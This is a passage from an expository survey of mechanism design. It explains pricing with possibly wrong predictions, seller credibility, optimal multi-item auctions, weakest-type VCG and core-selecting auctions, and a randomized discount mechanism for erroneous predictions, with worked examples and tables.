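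If the prediction is a hallucination, the buyer has practically no chance of guessing it, and the seller posts the hidden price. Let *q* be the probability that a buyer accepts the monopoly price. With probability 1 − *q* the hallucinated prediction is below the monopoly price, and the seller charges the monopoly price. Otherwise the prediction is above it. Posting such a prediction as the price would sell, on average, half as often as the monopoly price and at a higher price, so it would earn at least half the monopoly revenue. The price from step 1 earns at least as much. The seller therefore earns at least 1 − *q*/2 of the monopoly revenue, which is never less than half. For the uniform prior, the actual fraction is about 0.83.

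This mechanism guarantees less than the hidden price does for the uniform prior, but the buyer sees the price before she commits. She never pays more than the item is worth to her, so the mechanism also suits buyers who are cautious or short of money.

### What the buyer has to know

Tang and colleagues argue that buyers often know whether a prediction about them is reliable. A buyer who accepts tracking cookies and tells a chatbot a lot about herself can infer that the seller's model predicts her preferences correctly, while one who shops anonymously can infer that any prediction about her is generic. They also defend this assumption as a benchmark that isolates the effect of secrecy.

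But a buyer who knows what data she has shared may still not know what a model predicted from it. Suppose she knows only how often the predictor hallucinates. With the uniform prior and a hidden price equal to the prediction, she expects to pay a weighted average of her value and ½, so she buys only if her value is at least ½. A buyer with a value of 0.3 refuses even when the prediction is accurate, and consistency falls from 1 to 0. The table gives average revenue.

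| | 80% hallucinations | 30% hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction disclosed, best price | 0.270 | 0.403 |
| Hidden price, buyer knows whether it is accurate | 0.300 | 0.425 |
| Hidden price, buyer knows only the odds | 0.275 | 0.338 |

If the buyer does not know how accurate the predictor is, hiding the price still does slightly better than disclosing it when the predictor is poor, but much worse when the predictor is good. If a buyer values the item at 0.3 and wrongly believes that the prediction is accurate, she agrees to buy and pays 0.5 on average.

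Small errors are also a problem because they fit neither of the model's two cases. If the prediction is 1 per cent above the buyer's value and she knows it, she refuses the hidden price and the seller earns nothing. The earlier remedy of charging 80 per cent of the prediction works here too. When the prediction is a hallucination, the hidden price then averages 0.4, which 60 per cent of buyers accept, so the seller earns 0.24. With a uniform prior, the seller can therefore achieve *C* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.96 with some tolerance for error.

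In *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Hartline (2026) raises a more general concern about models in which buyers know more than the seller. If several buyers know the prior, the seller could ask them all to report it, compare their reports and earn as much as a fully informed seller. Hartline counts such results against the model that allows them. Having only one buyer limits this method because the seller has no other reports to compare with hers, though a buyer who correctly guesses the seller's secret prediction does something similar by proving that it was accurate.

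### Whether a seller can be trusted with the secret

With the hidden uniform price, a seller who always announced a price of 1 would collect 1 from every buyer who agreed to buy. A buyer whose prediction was a hallucination could not tell this from bad luck. If buyers expected this, almost all would refuse to buy. Lobel and colleagues call such full-surplus designs "highly non-credible", so they study disclosed predictions.

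Disclosure doesn't prove that the seller has reported the prediction honestly, but the buyer doesn't need proof. *Randomly Wrong Signals* points out that the best rule for disclosed predictions gives the seller the highest possible expected revenue given the true prediction, so the seller gains nothing by misreporting it. The buyer also sees her price before she decides whether to buy, so she can ignore how it was set.

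The guessing mechanism also shows the buyer the price first, but it still requires a seller who keeps promises. A wrong guess reveals that the prediction is a hallucination. If the prediction was 0.8, the seller would then rather charge 0.5 than the promised 0.8. A buyer who valued the item at 0.8, knew that the prediction was accurate and expected this price cut would guess wrong on purpose and pay 0.5. Tang and colleagues describe the guessing step as mainly a theoretical device. They recommend the broader principle of using an unreliable prediction inside a pricing rule that the seller doesn't fully disclose.

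A seller's private information can also undermine more ordinary auctions. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that when a seller has private information about her cost, even the optimal first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, is no longer credible, though an ascending auction can be. Akbarpour and Li reach a similar conclusion for bidders whose values tend to rise and fall together. If honest bidders must never lose money and must have no reason to lie whatever the others do, then under standard conditions the best auction is an ascending one, with a final reserve based on the prices at which the other bidders dropped out. This auction is credible, so a seller can use what rivals' bids reveal about a bidder, but she can't capture all of the surplus.

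Secrecy is easier to defend when the hidden number becomes public later. In *Pricing with an Informed Buyer* (Tang, Tao and Wang, 2026), the seller knows almost nothing about the market, and the buyer is a professional who knows it well. An heir selling a painting to a dealer, for example, could agree to take a fixed percentage of whatever a comparable painting fetches at a later auction. The dealer knows roughly what that will be on average and accepts if the painting is worth more to her. At 82.3 per cent, this earns at least 77.1 per cent of what a fully informed seller could earn, for a broad class of priors that includes uniform and exponential ones. A seller who uses the comparable sale to set the price beforehand can't guarantee more than 64.8 per cent. (The comparison isn't quite even, because the dealer has to commit before she knows the price.)

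The heir can't fake the result of a public auction, but a prediction of one buyer's value is rarely checked publicly. A seller who sealed the prediction before the buyer decided and opened it afterwards couldn't change it in between, but could still seal a 1 every time. To prevent that, an outsider, such as an independent data vendor, would have to produce and seal the prediction, and the buyer would have to trust that the vendor wasn't working with the seller.

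## Several items with correct information about the buyers

So far, sellers have offered a single item or copies of it. Selling several different items is harder, even when the seller knows the correct prior and needs no predictions.

### Why the best auction is hard to find

Suppose a buyer's values for two items are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and she values the pair at their sum. The monopoly price of each item is ½, so selling them separately earns 0.5 on average. Selling only the pair, for 0.82, earns 0.544, because the pair's value is easier to guess than either item's. A menu that offers each item at 2/3 and the pair at 0.86 earns 0.549. The best price for one item therefore depends on what else the seller offers.

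Myerson's adjusted values solve the problem for one item, but nobody has found an equally general method for several. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026), in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, list the main obstacles. Even with one buyer, the best mechanism may need lotteries, which give the buyer an item only with some probability, and its menu may contain infinitely many offers. Hart and Reny (2015), in *Maximal revenue with multiple goods*, show that the most a seller can earn may fall when the buyer's values rise, which can't happen with one item.

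The best auction for several items can be hard to compute. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies buyers who draw their values for every item independently from the same finite list. If the list has only two numbers, the paper gives the best auction for any number of buyers and items. With longer lists, finding the exact optimum is at least as hard as counting how many subsets of a set of numbers add up to a given total, a problem with no known fast algorithm. This holds even with a single buyer, and also with only two items.

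When a single buyer's values for the items are independent and additive, a seller can use one of two simple methods: sell each item separately or sell them all as one bundle. Giannakopoulos and Hahn prove that the better method earns at least 40 per cent of the optimal revenue, and they construct a case in which it earns only about 46 per cent.

The problem of selling two items to several bidders is still partly open, but Okada and Mikami (2026), in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items*, solved one case exactly and checked the main theorem in the proof assistant Lean. Two bidders have independent values for two items, each uniform between *c* and *c* + 1, and the solution holds when *c* is at least about 6.1.

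When *c* = 10, the best auction gives the items to different bidders only if each bidder's value for her item exceeds her rival's by more than 1/3. Otherwise, the bidder with the higher total gets both. If neither total exceeds 20.05, the seller keeps both items. This auction earns 20.79 on average, while VCG, which here is a second-price auction for each item, earns 20.67.

Suppose the first bidder values the two items at 10.9 and 10.3, and the second values them at 10.6 and 10.5. The efficient allocation gives the first item to the first bidder and the second item to the second bidder, for a welfare of 21.4, and VCG collects 10.6 + 10.3 = 20.9. The best auction gives both items to the first bidder, who values them at 21.2 in total, and charges her the second bidder's total, 21.1. The seller earns 0.2 more than under VCG, but the second item goes to the bidder who values it less.

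### Why sellers keep the efficient allocation

Some sellers won't give up efficiency for revenue. In *Efficient Mechanism Design*, Krishna and Perry (1998) had in mind governments that were selling state companies in Eastern Europe, the railways in Britain and radio spectrum in the United States. Congress had told the American regulator to ensure an "efficient and intensive use of the electromagnetic spectrum", and the auction's designers took this to mean that licences should go to whoever valued them most, with revenue as a secondary goal.

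One objection is that the buyers could resell the assets afterwards, so a government might as well maximise revenue. Krishna and Perry answer that assets this large are resold through bargaining between a few parties who each hide what the asset is worth to them, and that such bargaining often fails.

Keeping the efficient allocation also makes the problem much easier. It settles who gets what, and truthfulness then usually leaves the seller only one number to choose in each bidder's payment. Information about the bidder determines how high that number can be.

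### Charging for the weakest type

Suppose two bidders each want one of two items, X and Y. Bidder 1 values either item at 10. Bidder 2 values X at 5 and Y at 4. The efficient allocation gives Y to bidder 1 and X to bidder 2, for a total welfare of 15. Neither bidder's presence reduces the value the other gets, so VCG collects nothing.

Now suppose the seller knows only that bidder 1 values X at 7 or more. Her weakest possible type, the one that would add least to welfare, values X at 7 and Y at 0. If she had this type, the efficient allocation would give X to her and Y to bidder 2, for a welfare of 7 + 4 = 11. Bidder 2 gets a value of 5 in the actual allocation, so bidder 1 pays 11 − 5 = 6.

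This is weakest-type VCG. It keeps the efficient allocation $\alpha^*$ and charges bidder *i*

$$p_i=\min_{\tilde\theta_i} w(\tilde\theta_i,\theta_{-i})-\sum_{j\ne i}\theta_j[\alpha^*],$$

where the minimum covers every type $\tilde\theta_i$ that is consistent with the seller's information and the other bidders' reports. Ordinary VCG always uses a type of zero instead.

The first term doesn't depend on bidder *i*'s own report, so by the argument in the first section honest bidding is still optimal, and it gives her a gain of $w(\theta)$ minus that term. Because the seller's information is correct, her true type is one of the types in the minimum, so the first term is at most $w(\theta)$ and she never loses by taking part.

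The payment also equals her bid minus her information rent. Bidder 1 bids 10 for Y. The least welfare the seller could have expected was 11, and her presence raises it to 15. She keeps the difference of 4 as her information rent and pays 6. The table shows what she would pay if the seller knew more or less about her.

| What the seller knows about bidder 1 | Welfare with her weakest type | Information rent | Payment |
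|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| X is worth at least 1 to her | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| X is worth at least 7 to her | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| X and Y are each worth at least 7 to her | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| X is worth at least 10 to her | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| X and Y are each worth exactly 10 to her | 15 | 0 | 10 |

Knowing that X is worth at least 1 to her doesn't raise her payment, because a bidder with such a low value might add nothing to welfare. Knowing that X is worth at least 7 to her does raise it, even though she wins Y. The increase depends on how much welfare she is certain to add, so the seller doesn't need to know which item she will win.

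The information can also relate one bidder's value to another's. Suppose the seller knows that X is worth at least twice as much to bidder 1 as to bidder 2. If bidder 2 truthfully reports 5, X is worth at least 10 to bidder 1, who then pays 9. Balcan and colleagues note a loose resemblance to Crémer and McLean's auctions, in which the seller also uses one bidder's report to charge another, but here no truthful bidder pays more than her value.

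### A fake bidder would spoil the auction

The seller would not get the same result by entering a fake bidder who values X at 7 and Y at 0 and running ordinary VCG. The fake bidder would win X, because 7 is more than bidder 2's value of 5. Bidder 2 would then get nothing, and welfare for the real bidders would fall from 15 to 10. Bidder 1 would still win Y but would pay only 4.

Weakest-type VCG uses the weakest type in place of bidder 1 only to calculate her payment, not to allocate items, so bidder 2 can't lose X to it. Balcan and colleagues describe weakest types as a sophisticated form of reserve prices. With a single item, the two are the same, so a seller who knows that a bidder's value is at least 7 charges her 7 or the highest rival bid, whichever is larger.

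### Why no efficient auction earns more

When the seller knows only that X is worth at least 7 to bidder 1, that bidder in effect faces a price of 7 for X and 6 for Y. A seller who insists on the efficient allocation can't raise either price.

Bidder 2 gains 1 more from X than from Y, so the efficient allocation gives X to bidder 1 only if she values X over Y by more than 1. To make her choose X in exactly those cases, X must cost exactly 1 more than Y. The seller can therefore only raise or lower both prices together. As far as the seller knows, bidder 1 could value X at 7 and Y at 0. In that case she must get X, and she won't pay more than 7, so the highest possible prices are 7 for X and 6 for Y.

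The general proof has the same two steps, and the first is revenue equivalence. If the set of possible types is convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible types is also possible, then two truthful payment rules with the same allocation can differ for each bidder only by an amount that depends on the others' reports. Suppose a truthful rule has the same allocation as weakest-type VCG but collects more for some list of reports. Then at least one bidder pays more under that rule, and she would pay the same extra amount whatever she reported, as long as the others' reports stayed the same.

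The second step is to suppose that this bidder has her weakest type. Weakest-type VCG already charges that type her full value, so charging her more would leave her worse off than staying away. Balcan and colleagues conclude that no efficient, truthful and individually rational auction collects more than weakest-type VCG on any list of reports, not just on average.

Krishna and Perry proved an average-case version in 1998. Their bidders draw types independently from known priors, and honesty only has to be the best choice on average over the rivals' types. This allows many more auctions, but the one that earns the most still makes honesty optimal whatever the rivals report. The seller picks one weakest type for each bidder in advance by averaging over the rivals' types, so an honest bidder gains or breaks even on average but may lose in a particular auction.

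If a bidder could have any values from zero upwards, her weakest type values everything at zero, and weakest-type VCG is the same as VCG. In such cases, a seller who insists on efficiency can earn more than VCG only by knowing more about the bidders, because changing the payment formula alone would not raise revenue.

The limit on payments also supports the argument about resale. Suppose an owner and a buyer each value an asset between 0 and 1, and an intermediary wants it to change hands whenever the buyer values it more. The weakest buyer type values it at 0, and the owner type hardest to persuade values it at 1. If the owner values it at 0.3 and the buyer at 0.8, the buyer pays 0.3, the owner receives 0.8 and the intermediary loses 0.5. Since no efficient rule can collect more on average than this one, private trade can't always reach the efficient outcome without a subsidy.

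### Computing the weakest type

The weakest type is the possible type that makes the largest welfare as small as possible. Balcan and colleagues write this as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear. It works whenever linear constraints can express the seller's information. For bidder 1, write *x* and *y* for her possible values for X and Y, and γ for the largest welfare. The program is

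$$\min\ \gamma\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+4\le\gamma,\quad y+5\le\gamma,\quad 5\le\gamma,\quad x\ge 7,\quad y\ge 0.$$

The first three constraints cover the outcomes in which the buyer gets X, Y or nothing, and the last two describe what the seller knows. The smallest possible γ is 11. Any *y* up to 6 gives this value, so there are many weakest types, but they all lead to the same payment.

Every possible outcome needs its own constraint, and with 10 bidders and 20 items there are 11²⁰ ways to allocate the items, or almost 7 × 10²⁰. The seller can avoid listing them all by using a routine that finds the efficient allocation for any given bids. Any efficient auction already needs such a routine.

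1. Start with the constraint for one outcome, such as the actual efficient allocation. Here that is *y* + 5 ≤ γ, and the program returns *x* = 7, *y* = 0 and γ = 5.
2. Run the routine with this candidate type in place of bidder 1. It finds a welfare of 11, by giving X to her and Y to bidder 2.
3. Since 11 is more than γ, add the constraint for that outcome, *x* + 4 ≤ γ, and solve again. The program returns γ = 11.
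4. Run the routine again. The largest welfare is now 11, which doesn't exceed γ, so 11 is the answer.

Balcan and colleagues prove that a method based on the same check needs a number of calls to the routine that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The program also needs variables only for the outcomes that appear in the seller's information, because the weakest type values all the others at zero.

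### Information with gaps

Weakest-type VCG can raise less revenue than possible when the set of possible types has gaps. Suppose a bidder's value for a single item is either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and her only rival bids 1.5. She can win only if her value is at least 2, so the seller can charge her 2. Weakest-type VCG charges 1.5, because it sets the price using all her possible types, including those that would lose.

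Krishna and Perry used this set of values to show that revenue equivalence can fail. If the rival's value is uniform between 0 and 3, the seller can run a second-price auction and charge an entry fee of 1/6 to anyone who reports a value above 2. A bidder with a value of 2 expects to gain 2/3 before the fee if she reports truthfully and 1/2 if she reports 1, so 1/6 is the highest fee that gives her no reason to lie.

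A seller's information about a buyer often leaves gaps between the values the buyer might have. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) gives the example of a developer who will bid over $10 million for rights in either San Francisco or New York, but not both. A seller may also know that a bidder will either ignore a package or offer at least $5 million for it. Or the auction software may accept bids only in fixed steps, a rule the American spectrum regulator tried in order to stop bidders from signalling to each other through exact bid amounts.

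In the two-item example, suppose the seller knows that bidder 1 is one of two kinds of buyer. A specialist values X at 7 or more and has no use for Y. A generalist values Y at 7 or more, and X at no more than Y. Bidder 1 is a generalist, but the seller doesn't know that. The weakest type is still a specialist who values X at 7, so weakest-type VCG charges bidder 1 the same 6 for Y. But the seller could charge 7 for either item. A specialist would be willing to pay 7 for X, and a generalist would be willing to pay 7 for Y and would have no reason to switch to X at the same price.

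The price of Y must be low enough that a generalist doesn't gain by pretending to be a specialist. Suppose generalists may value X at up to 0.5 more than Y. One of them might value X at 10.5 and Y at 10. She should still get Y, because bidder 2 gains 1 more from X than from Y. If both items cost 7, she would claim to be a specialist to get X, so the price of Y can't exceed 6.5.

Prasad and colleagues find the best payments by treating these limits as distances on a map with a starting point and a point for each outcome. Roads from the starting point represent individual rationality, and roads between outcomes represent truthfulness.

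| Road | Length in the example | What the length measures |
|---|---|---|
| Start to X | 11 | Lowest welfare when she should get X |
| Start to Y | 12 | Lowest welfare when she should get Y |
| X to Y | 0.5 | Smallest welfare loss from giving her X when she should get Y |
| Y to X | 6 | Smallest welfare loss from giving her Y when she should get X |

The first term of her payment for each outcome is the length of the shortest route to it from the start. For X this is the direct road, 11, so she pays 11 − 4 = 7. For Y the direct road is 12, but the route through X is shorter, 11 + 0.5 = 11.5, so she pays 11.5 − 5 = 6.5. In general, the shortest routes give the highest payment for each outcome that truthfulness and individual rationality allow, and the seller can charge all of these payments at once. Prasad and colleagues prove that the resulting auction is the only one that maximizes revenue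 among efficient auctions.

In one of the paper's examples, the difference is larger. One bidder offers 5 for item A, a second offers 3 for item B, and a third offers 1 for item A. The seller knows that the first bidder wants exactly one of the items and will bid at least 4 for it, but not which one she wants. VCG charges her 1, weakest-type VCG charges 2, and the best efficient auction charges 4.

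A graph with one node for every outcome would be enormous in a large auction. Prasad and colleagues also give a version with one node for each connected piece of the set of possible types. If the seller's information divides a bidder's types into five pieces, this graph has only six nodes, one for each piece and one more. When the types form a single connected piece, even a nonconvex one, weakest-type VCG is already the best efficient auction. Computing the edge lengths efficiently remains an open problem.

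### Losers who offered more

When bidders want packages of items, VCG may not only raise little revenue but also charge the winners less for some items than a losing bidder offered for them. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) adapts an example with three items, *a*, *b* and *c*. Bidders 1, 2 and 3 win *a*, *b* and *c* respectively with bids of 20 each. The losing bids are 10 for each single item, 28 for *a* and *b* together, 26 for *a* and *c*, 23 for *b* and *c*, and 41 for all three. VCG charges each winner 10, so the seller collects 30 despite the offer of 41 for the same items.

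Payments are in the core if the allocation is efficient, no winner pays more than her bid, and no group of bidders could offer the seller a better deal. Formally, for every set *C* of bidders, the winners outside *C* must together pay at least the loss their presence causes to *C*:

$$\sum_{i\notin C}p_i\ \ge\ w(\theta_C)-\sum_{j\in C}\theta_j[\alpha^*],$$

where $w(\theta_C)$ is the most welfare the bidders in *C* could reach with all the items to themselves. In the example, the winners of *a* and *b* must together pay at least 28, those of *a* and *c* at least 26, those of *b* and *c* at least 23, and all three at least 41. Each must also pay at least 10.

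Governments in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and several other countries have used auctions with core payments to sell spectrum licences. The usual rules choose core payments with the lowest total, which is 41 in this example. Of the core payments with that total, one rule chooses 14, 14 and 13 because they are closest to VCG's payments.

These auctions are not truthful. If bidder 1 bids just over 10 instead of 20, she still wins *a* and pays at most just over 10, which is almost 4 less than if she bids honestly. Earlier research had shown that, if the seller knows nothing about the bidders, a truthful auction with core payments exists only when VCG's payments are in the core. That rarely happens when bidders value some packages at more than the sum of their parts.

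Information about the bidders can make it possible for a truthful efficient auction to have core payments. Prasad and colleagues prove that, when the set of possible types is convex, this depends on whether the weakest-type payments are in the core. If they are outside it, any core payments charge at least one winner more than her weakest-type payment, which is the most a truthful efficient auction can charge her, so no truthful auction has core payments. If they are in the core, weakest-type VCG is truthful and has core payments, and there may be infinitely many other such auctions.

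When the weakest-type payments are outside the core, Prasad and colleagues suggest choosing the core payments with the lowest total among those that are at least as high as the weakest-type payment for every winner. Under such a rule, a winner's best lie is to bid exactly her weakest-type payment for the package she wins and nothing for anything else. She still wins, and saves the difference between her core payment and her weakest-type payment. The weakest-type payments don't depend on which core payments the seller picks, so choosing the lowest total minimises the sum of what the winners could gain by lying.

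Suppose the seller in the example knows that bidder 2 values *b* at 17 or more and that bidder 3 values *c* at 15 or more. The table compares the payments.

| Auction | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 | Total | In the core? | Winners' total gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | No | 0 |
| Core payments closest to VCG | 14 | 14 | 13 | 41 | Yes | 11 |
| Weakest-type VCG | 10 | 17 | 15 | 42 | No | 0 |
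| Core payments closest to weakest-type VCG | 11 | 17 | 15 | 43 | Yes | 1 |

Weakest-type VCG collects more than the usual core payments, but its outcome is outside the core because bidders 1 and 2 pay only 27 for items that a rival would pay 28 for. Raising bidder 1's payment by 1 is enough to put the outcome in the core. The seller then earns 2 more than with the usual core payments, and the winners have far less to gain by lying.

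### How much the information helped in simulations

Prasad and colleagues tested these rules on simulated auctions from a standard generator that imitates real uses of package bidding. The main test used 600 auctions with 64 or 128 items and between 250 and 1,000 bids. The seller had 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 randomly generated constraints on each bidder's values. Each constraint gave a lower limit on a weighted sum of the bidder's values, set between 50% and 100% of the true sum.

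Winners always had much less to gain from lying under the new rules than under the usual core rules, and adding constraints consistently reduced that gain further. The gain was smaller even with few constraints, because the weakest-type payments were already far above VCG's and so much closer to the core. With up to eight constraints per bidder, revenue was little higher than under the usual core rules. With sixteen, the new rules closed nearly half the gap between the usual core revenue and total welfare.

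Information rarely made a truthful core auction possible. In 2 per cent of the auctions with one constraint per bidder, weakest-type payments were in the core and VCG payments were not. With sixteen constraints, this happened in 4.2 per cent. The impossibility result therefore still applied to most of these auctions.

In 7.5 per cent of the auctions, VCG's payments were in the core but were all zero, so the usual core rules also collected nothing. This happens in the two-item example, where the core allows any payment up to 10 from bidder 1 and up to 5 from bidder 2, including zero from both. No loser has any complaint, so requiring core payments doesn't help the seller, but a seller who knows that X is worth at least 7 to bidder 1 still earns 6.

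The main practical drawback is computing time. Prasad and colleagues used the linear program described earlier, adding constraints as needed. With eight constraints per bidder, calculating all the weakest-type payments typically took 4 seconds for 64 items and 250 bids, and 47 seconds for 128 items and 500 bids. An alternative linear program was slower on every auction. In tests with up to 1,000 bids, the slowest calculation took about 13 hours, compared with about 5 hours for the slowest VCG calculation. That would be acceptable for a spectrum sale but not for an auction that has to finish in minutes.

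The simulated information was always true, and it took the form of random constraints, which may not resemble what a seller would know. Prasad and colleagues call for more realistic models of sellers' knowledge and leave open how to design core auctions when that knowledge contains small errors.

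## Several items with predictions that may be wrong

In the last section, the seller knew for certain that item X was worth at least 7 to bidder 1. Most sellers have only an estimate, which may be too high. Balcan and colleagues keep the weakest-type payment, but they treat the seller's information as a guess and exclude any bidder whom the seller would overcharge by relying on it.

As before, the prediction can be any set of types for a bidder, and it can depend on the other bids. For example, if the seller predicts that X is worth at least 2.1 times as much to bidder 1 as to bidder 2, and bidder 2 bids 5, then the seller predicts that X is worth at least 10.5 to bidder 1.

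### Measuring the error in welfare

In the two-item example, bidder 1 values either item at 10, and bidder 2 values X at 5 and Y at 4. The efficient allocation gives Y to bidder 1 and X to bidder 2, for a welfare of 15. Suppose the seller predicts that X is worth at least *t* to bidder 1, where *t* is more than 1. The weakest type consistent with this prediction values X at *t* and Y at nothing, and the largest welfare with that type is *t* + 4. Bidder 2 gets 5 in the efficient allocation, so bidder 1 pays (*t* + 4) − 5 = *t* − 1 for Y.

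X is worth 10 to her, so any *t* above 10 is a false prediction. She accepts any price up to 10, so the seller still makes the sale as long as *t* is at most 11. With a false prediction of 10.5, the seller earns 9.5, which is more than the 9 from the true prediction. With *t* = 12 the price is 11, and the seller loses the sale.

Balcan and colleagues therefore measure error in welfare. The error in a prediction about bidder *i* is the welfare with the weakest predicted type minus the true welfare:

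$$\mathrm{err}_i=\min_{\tilde\theta_i\in T_i}w(\tilde\theta_i,\theta_{-i})-w(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),$$

where $T_i$ is the predicted set. In the example the error is (*t* + 4) − 15 = *t* − 11. If it is zero or negative, the bidder pays her value minus the size of the error, which is her information rent. If it is positive, the payment would exceed her value by that amount.

When no error is positive, revenue is OPT minus the total size of the errors. For example, if the seller predicts that X is worth at least 10.5 to bidder 1 and at least 4 to bidder 2, the errors are −0.5 and −1, the payments are 9.5 and 4, and revenue is 15 − 1.5 = 13.5.

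The measure reduces any prediction to one number per bidder, so a prediction can have zero error without identifying the right item. For example, the seller might predict that bidder 1 values X at exactly 11 and has no use for Y. Both claims are false, but the predicted welfare is 15, the error is zero and the seller collects the full 10 for Y.

In large auctions, the number of possible packages is enormous. Balcan and colleagues mention that spectrum auctions in the United Kingdom and Canada limited how many packages each bidder could bid on. It is very hard to predict which packages a telephone company will choose, but the payment requires only a prediction of how strong a competitor the company will be, which is easier to make.

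Balcan and colleagues used a different measure in their 2023 conference paper, based on the distance between the true type and the predicted ones. By that measure, the prediction of 11 for X and nothing for Y is off by 10, because bidder 1 values Y at 10. They replaced this measure in the journal version. The welfare error is never larger than the distance between the true type and the weakest predicted type, so a prediction that is close in distance is also close in welfare.

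### Trusting, discarding and discounting

The simplest mechanism charges every bidder the weakest-type payment and excludes anyone whose payment would exceed her value. It earns all of OPT when every error is zero, but nothing when every error is positive, even if the errors are tiny.

An excluded bidder's items go to nobody, even if a rival wants them, because otherwise the rival would have a reason to lie. Suppose a seller of one item predicts that it is worth at least twice as much to the first bidder as to the second. The true values are 8 and 3, so the first bidder pays 6, twice the second's bid. If the second bids 5 instead, her price rises to 10, which is more than the item is worth to her, and she is excluded. If the item then went to the second bidder, he would get it for nothing by overstating his value.

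A seller could hedge by ignoring the predictions and running VCG with probability β. If β is ½ and *t* is 11, the seller earns 5 on average from bidder 1. If *t* is 11.01, the seller earns nothing from bidder 1, who refuses the predicted payment and is charged zero under VCG. The mechanism still does well on the two usual measures, with a revenue consistency of 1 − β and a robustness of β relative to VCG revenue. Balcan and colleagues call such ratios trivial to achieve and focus on error tolerance instead.

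As with a single buyer, a fixed discount only moves the point at which revenue collapses. If the seller subtracts 1 from the predicted welfare, they earn 10 when the prediction is 12 but nothing when it is 12.01.

Any mechanism that collects a bidder's full value whenever the prediction is exactly right loses her if the prediction is even slightly too high. To average 10 from a bidder who never pays more than 10, the seller must charge her exactly 10 every time. The payment can't depend on her own bid, so a bidder who adds only 9.99 to welfare faces the same payment and drops out.

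### A random discount

Balcan and colleagues draw the discount at random. Their mechanism uses the welfare that the prediction says bidder *i* adds at the least, which is

$$\Delta_i=\min_{\tilde\theta_i\in T_i}w(\tilde\theta_i,\theta_{-i})-w(0,\theta_{-i}).$$

It also has two settings for each bidder, a rate *L* above 1 and a stopping distance γ between 0 and Δ. (Here γ is neither the discount factor nor the probability of earlier sections.)

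1. Collect the bids and find the efficient allocation.
2. Charge the VCG payment to any bidder whose Δ is zero, because the prediction doesn't show that she adds anything.
3. For every other bidder, let *K* be the logarithm of Δ/γ to base *L*, rounded up, and draw a whole number *k* from 0 to *K*, each equally likely.
4. Set her payment at the VCG payment plus a surcharge of $\Delta(1-1/L^k)$.
5. Exclude her if this is more than her value for what she would receive.

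With *L* = 2, each step halves the distance between the surcharge and Δ, and the steps stop once that distance is at most γ. The surcharge depends only on the prediction and the other bids, so the mechanism is truthful. It is also welfare consistent, meaning it chooses the efficient allocation whenever every bidder's true type is in her predicted set.

Suppose *t* is 12, *L* is 2 and γ is 1. The weakest predicted type gives a welfare of 16 and bidder 2 alone gives 5, so Δ is 11. Since log₂ 11 is about 3.5, *K* is 4. The five possible payments are 0, 5.5, 8.25, 9.625 and about 10.31. Bidder 1 accepts the first four, and the seller earns 23.375 ÷ 5 = 4.675 on average.

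The discount loses a lot of revenue when the prediction is right. With *t* = 11, the payments are 0, 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375, which average 6.125, while full trust earns 10. The table shows average revenue from bidder 1 for two values of γ.

| Predicted minimum for X | Error | Full trust | *L* = 2, γ = 1 | *L* = 2, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4 | 6 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 10.5 | −0.5 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
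| 11 | 0 | 10 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| 11.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 9 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

When the prediction is an underestimate, bidder 1 accepts every possible payment, and the payments shrink in proportion to Δ, so revenue falls roughly linearly. When it is an overestimate, she starts to refuse the highest payments, one at a time. For γ = 1 this happens when *t* passes 11.67, 12.43 and 14.33, and each time the seller loses a fifth of the sales. When *t* passes 17, the mechanism adds a sixth payment, which bidder 1 refuses, and once *t* passes 21 she accepts only the payment of zero. Between these points revenue rises a little, because the payments she still accepts grow with the prediction.

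A smaller γ adds more payments close to the prediction. This earns more when the prediction is right or too low, but even a modest overestimate then makes most of the payments fail.

Xu and Lu's proof that revenue must drop sharply applies to auctions that don't randomise, so it doesn't rule out these smaller steps.

### What the mechanism guarantees

When the error is positive, a bidder accepts *k* = 0, 1 and so on up to *k*\*, which is the logarithm of Δ/err to base *L*, rounded down. (When the error is zero or negative, she accepts every *k*.) She therefore stays in the auction with probability

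$$q=\frac{1+\min\{K,k^*\}}{1+K}.$$

Her expected value from the auction is *q* times her value for the efficient allocation. Writing $v_i$ for that value, Balcan and colleagues prove that her expected payment is at least

$$q\,(v_i+\mathrm{err}_i)-\frac{\Delta_i}{K+1}\cdot\frac{L}{L-1}.$$

For *t* = 12 the approximation gives 0.8 × 11 − 4.4 = 4.4, close to the actual 4.675. For *t* = 11 it gives 6, and the actual value is 6.125. The last term, 4.4, is the cost of discounting and doesn't depend on the error.

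If every error is zero or negative, no bidder leaves, so welfare equals OPT. With *t* = 12, bidder 1 gets Y four times out of five, and welfare averages 13 instead of 15.

With a perfect prediction, a seller can get arbitrarily close to a bidder's full value by shrinking γ, but γ has to become extremely small. To come within 1 of bidder 1's value of 10, the formula of Balcan and colleagues requires a γ of about 0.00001. The mechanism then has 21 possible payments and earns about 9.05 when *t* is 11, but only about 1.1 when *t* is 12.

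The mechanism charges the VCG payment with probability 1/(1 + *K*), however bad the prediction. Its average revenue is therefore at least that share of VCG revenue, but the share can be small. Suppose two bidders value a single item at 10 and 9, and the seller predicts that it is worth at least 30 to the first. VCG earns 9. With *L* = 2 and γ = 1, there are six possible payments, the first bidder accepts only the lowest, and the seller earns 1.5 on average.

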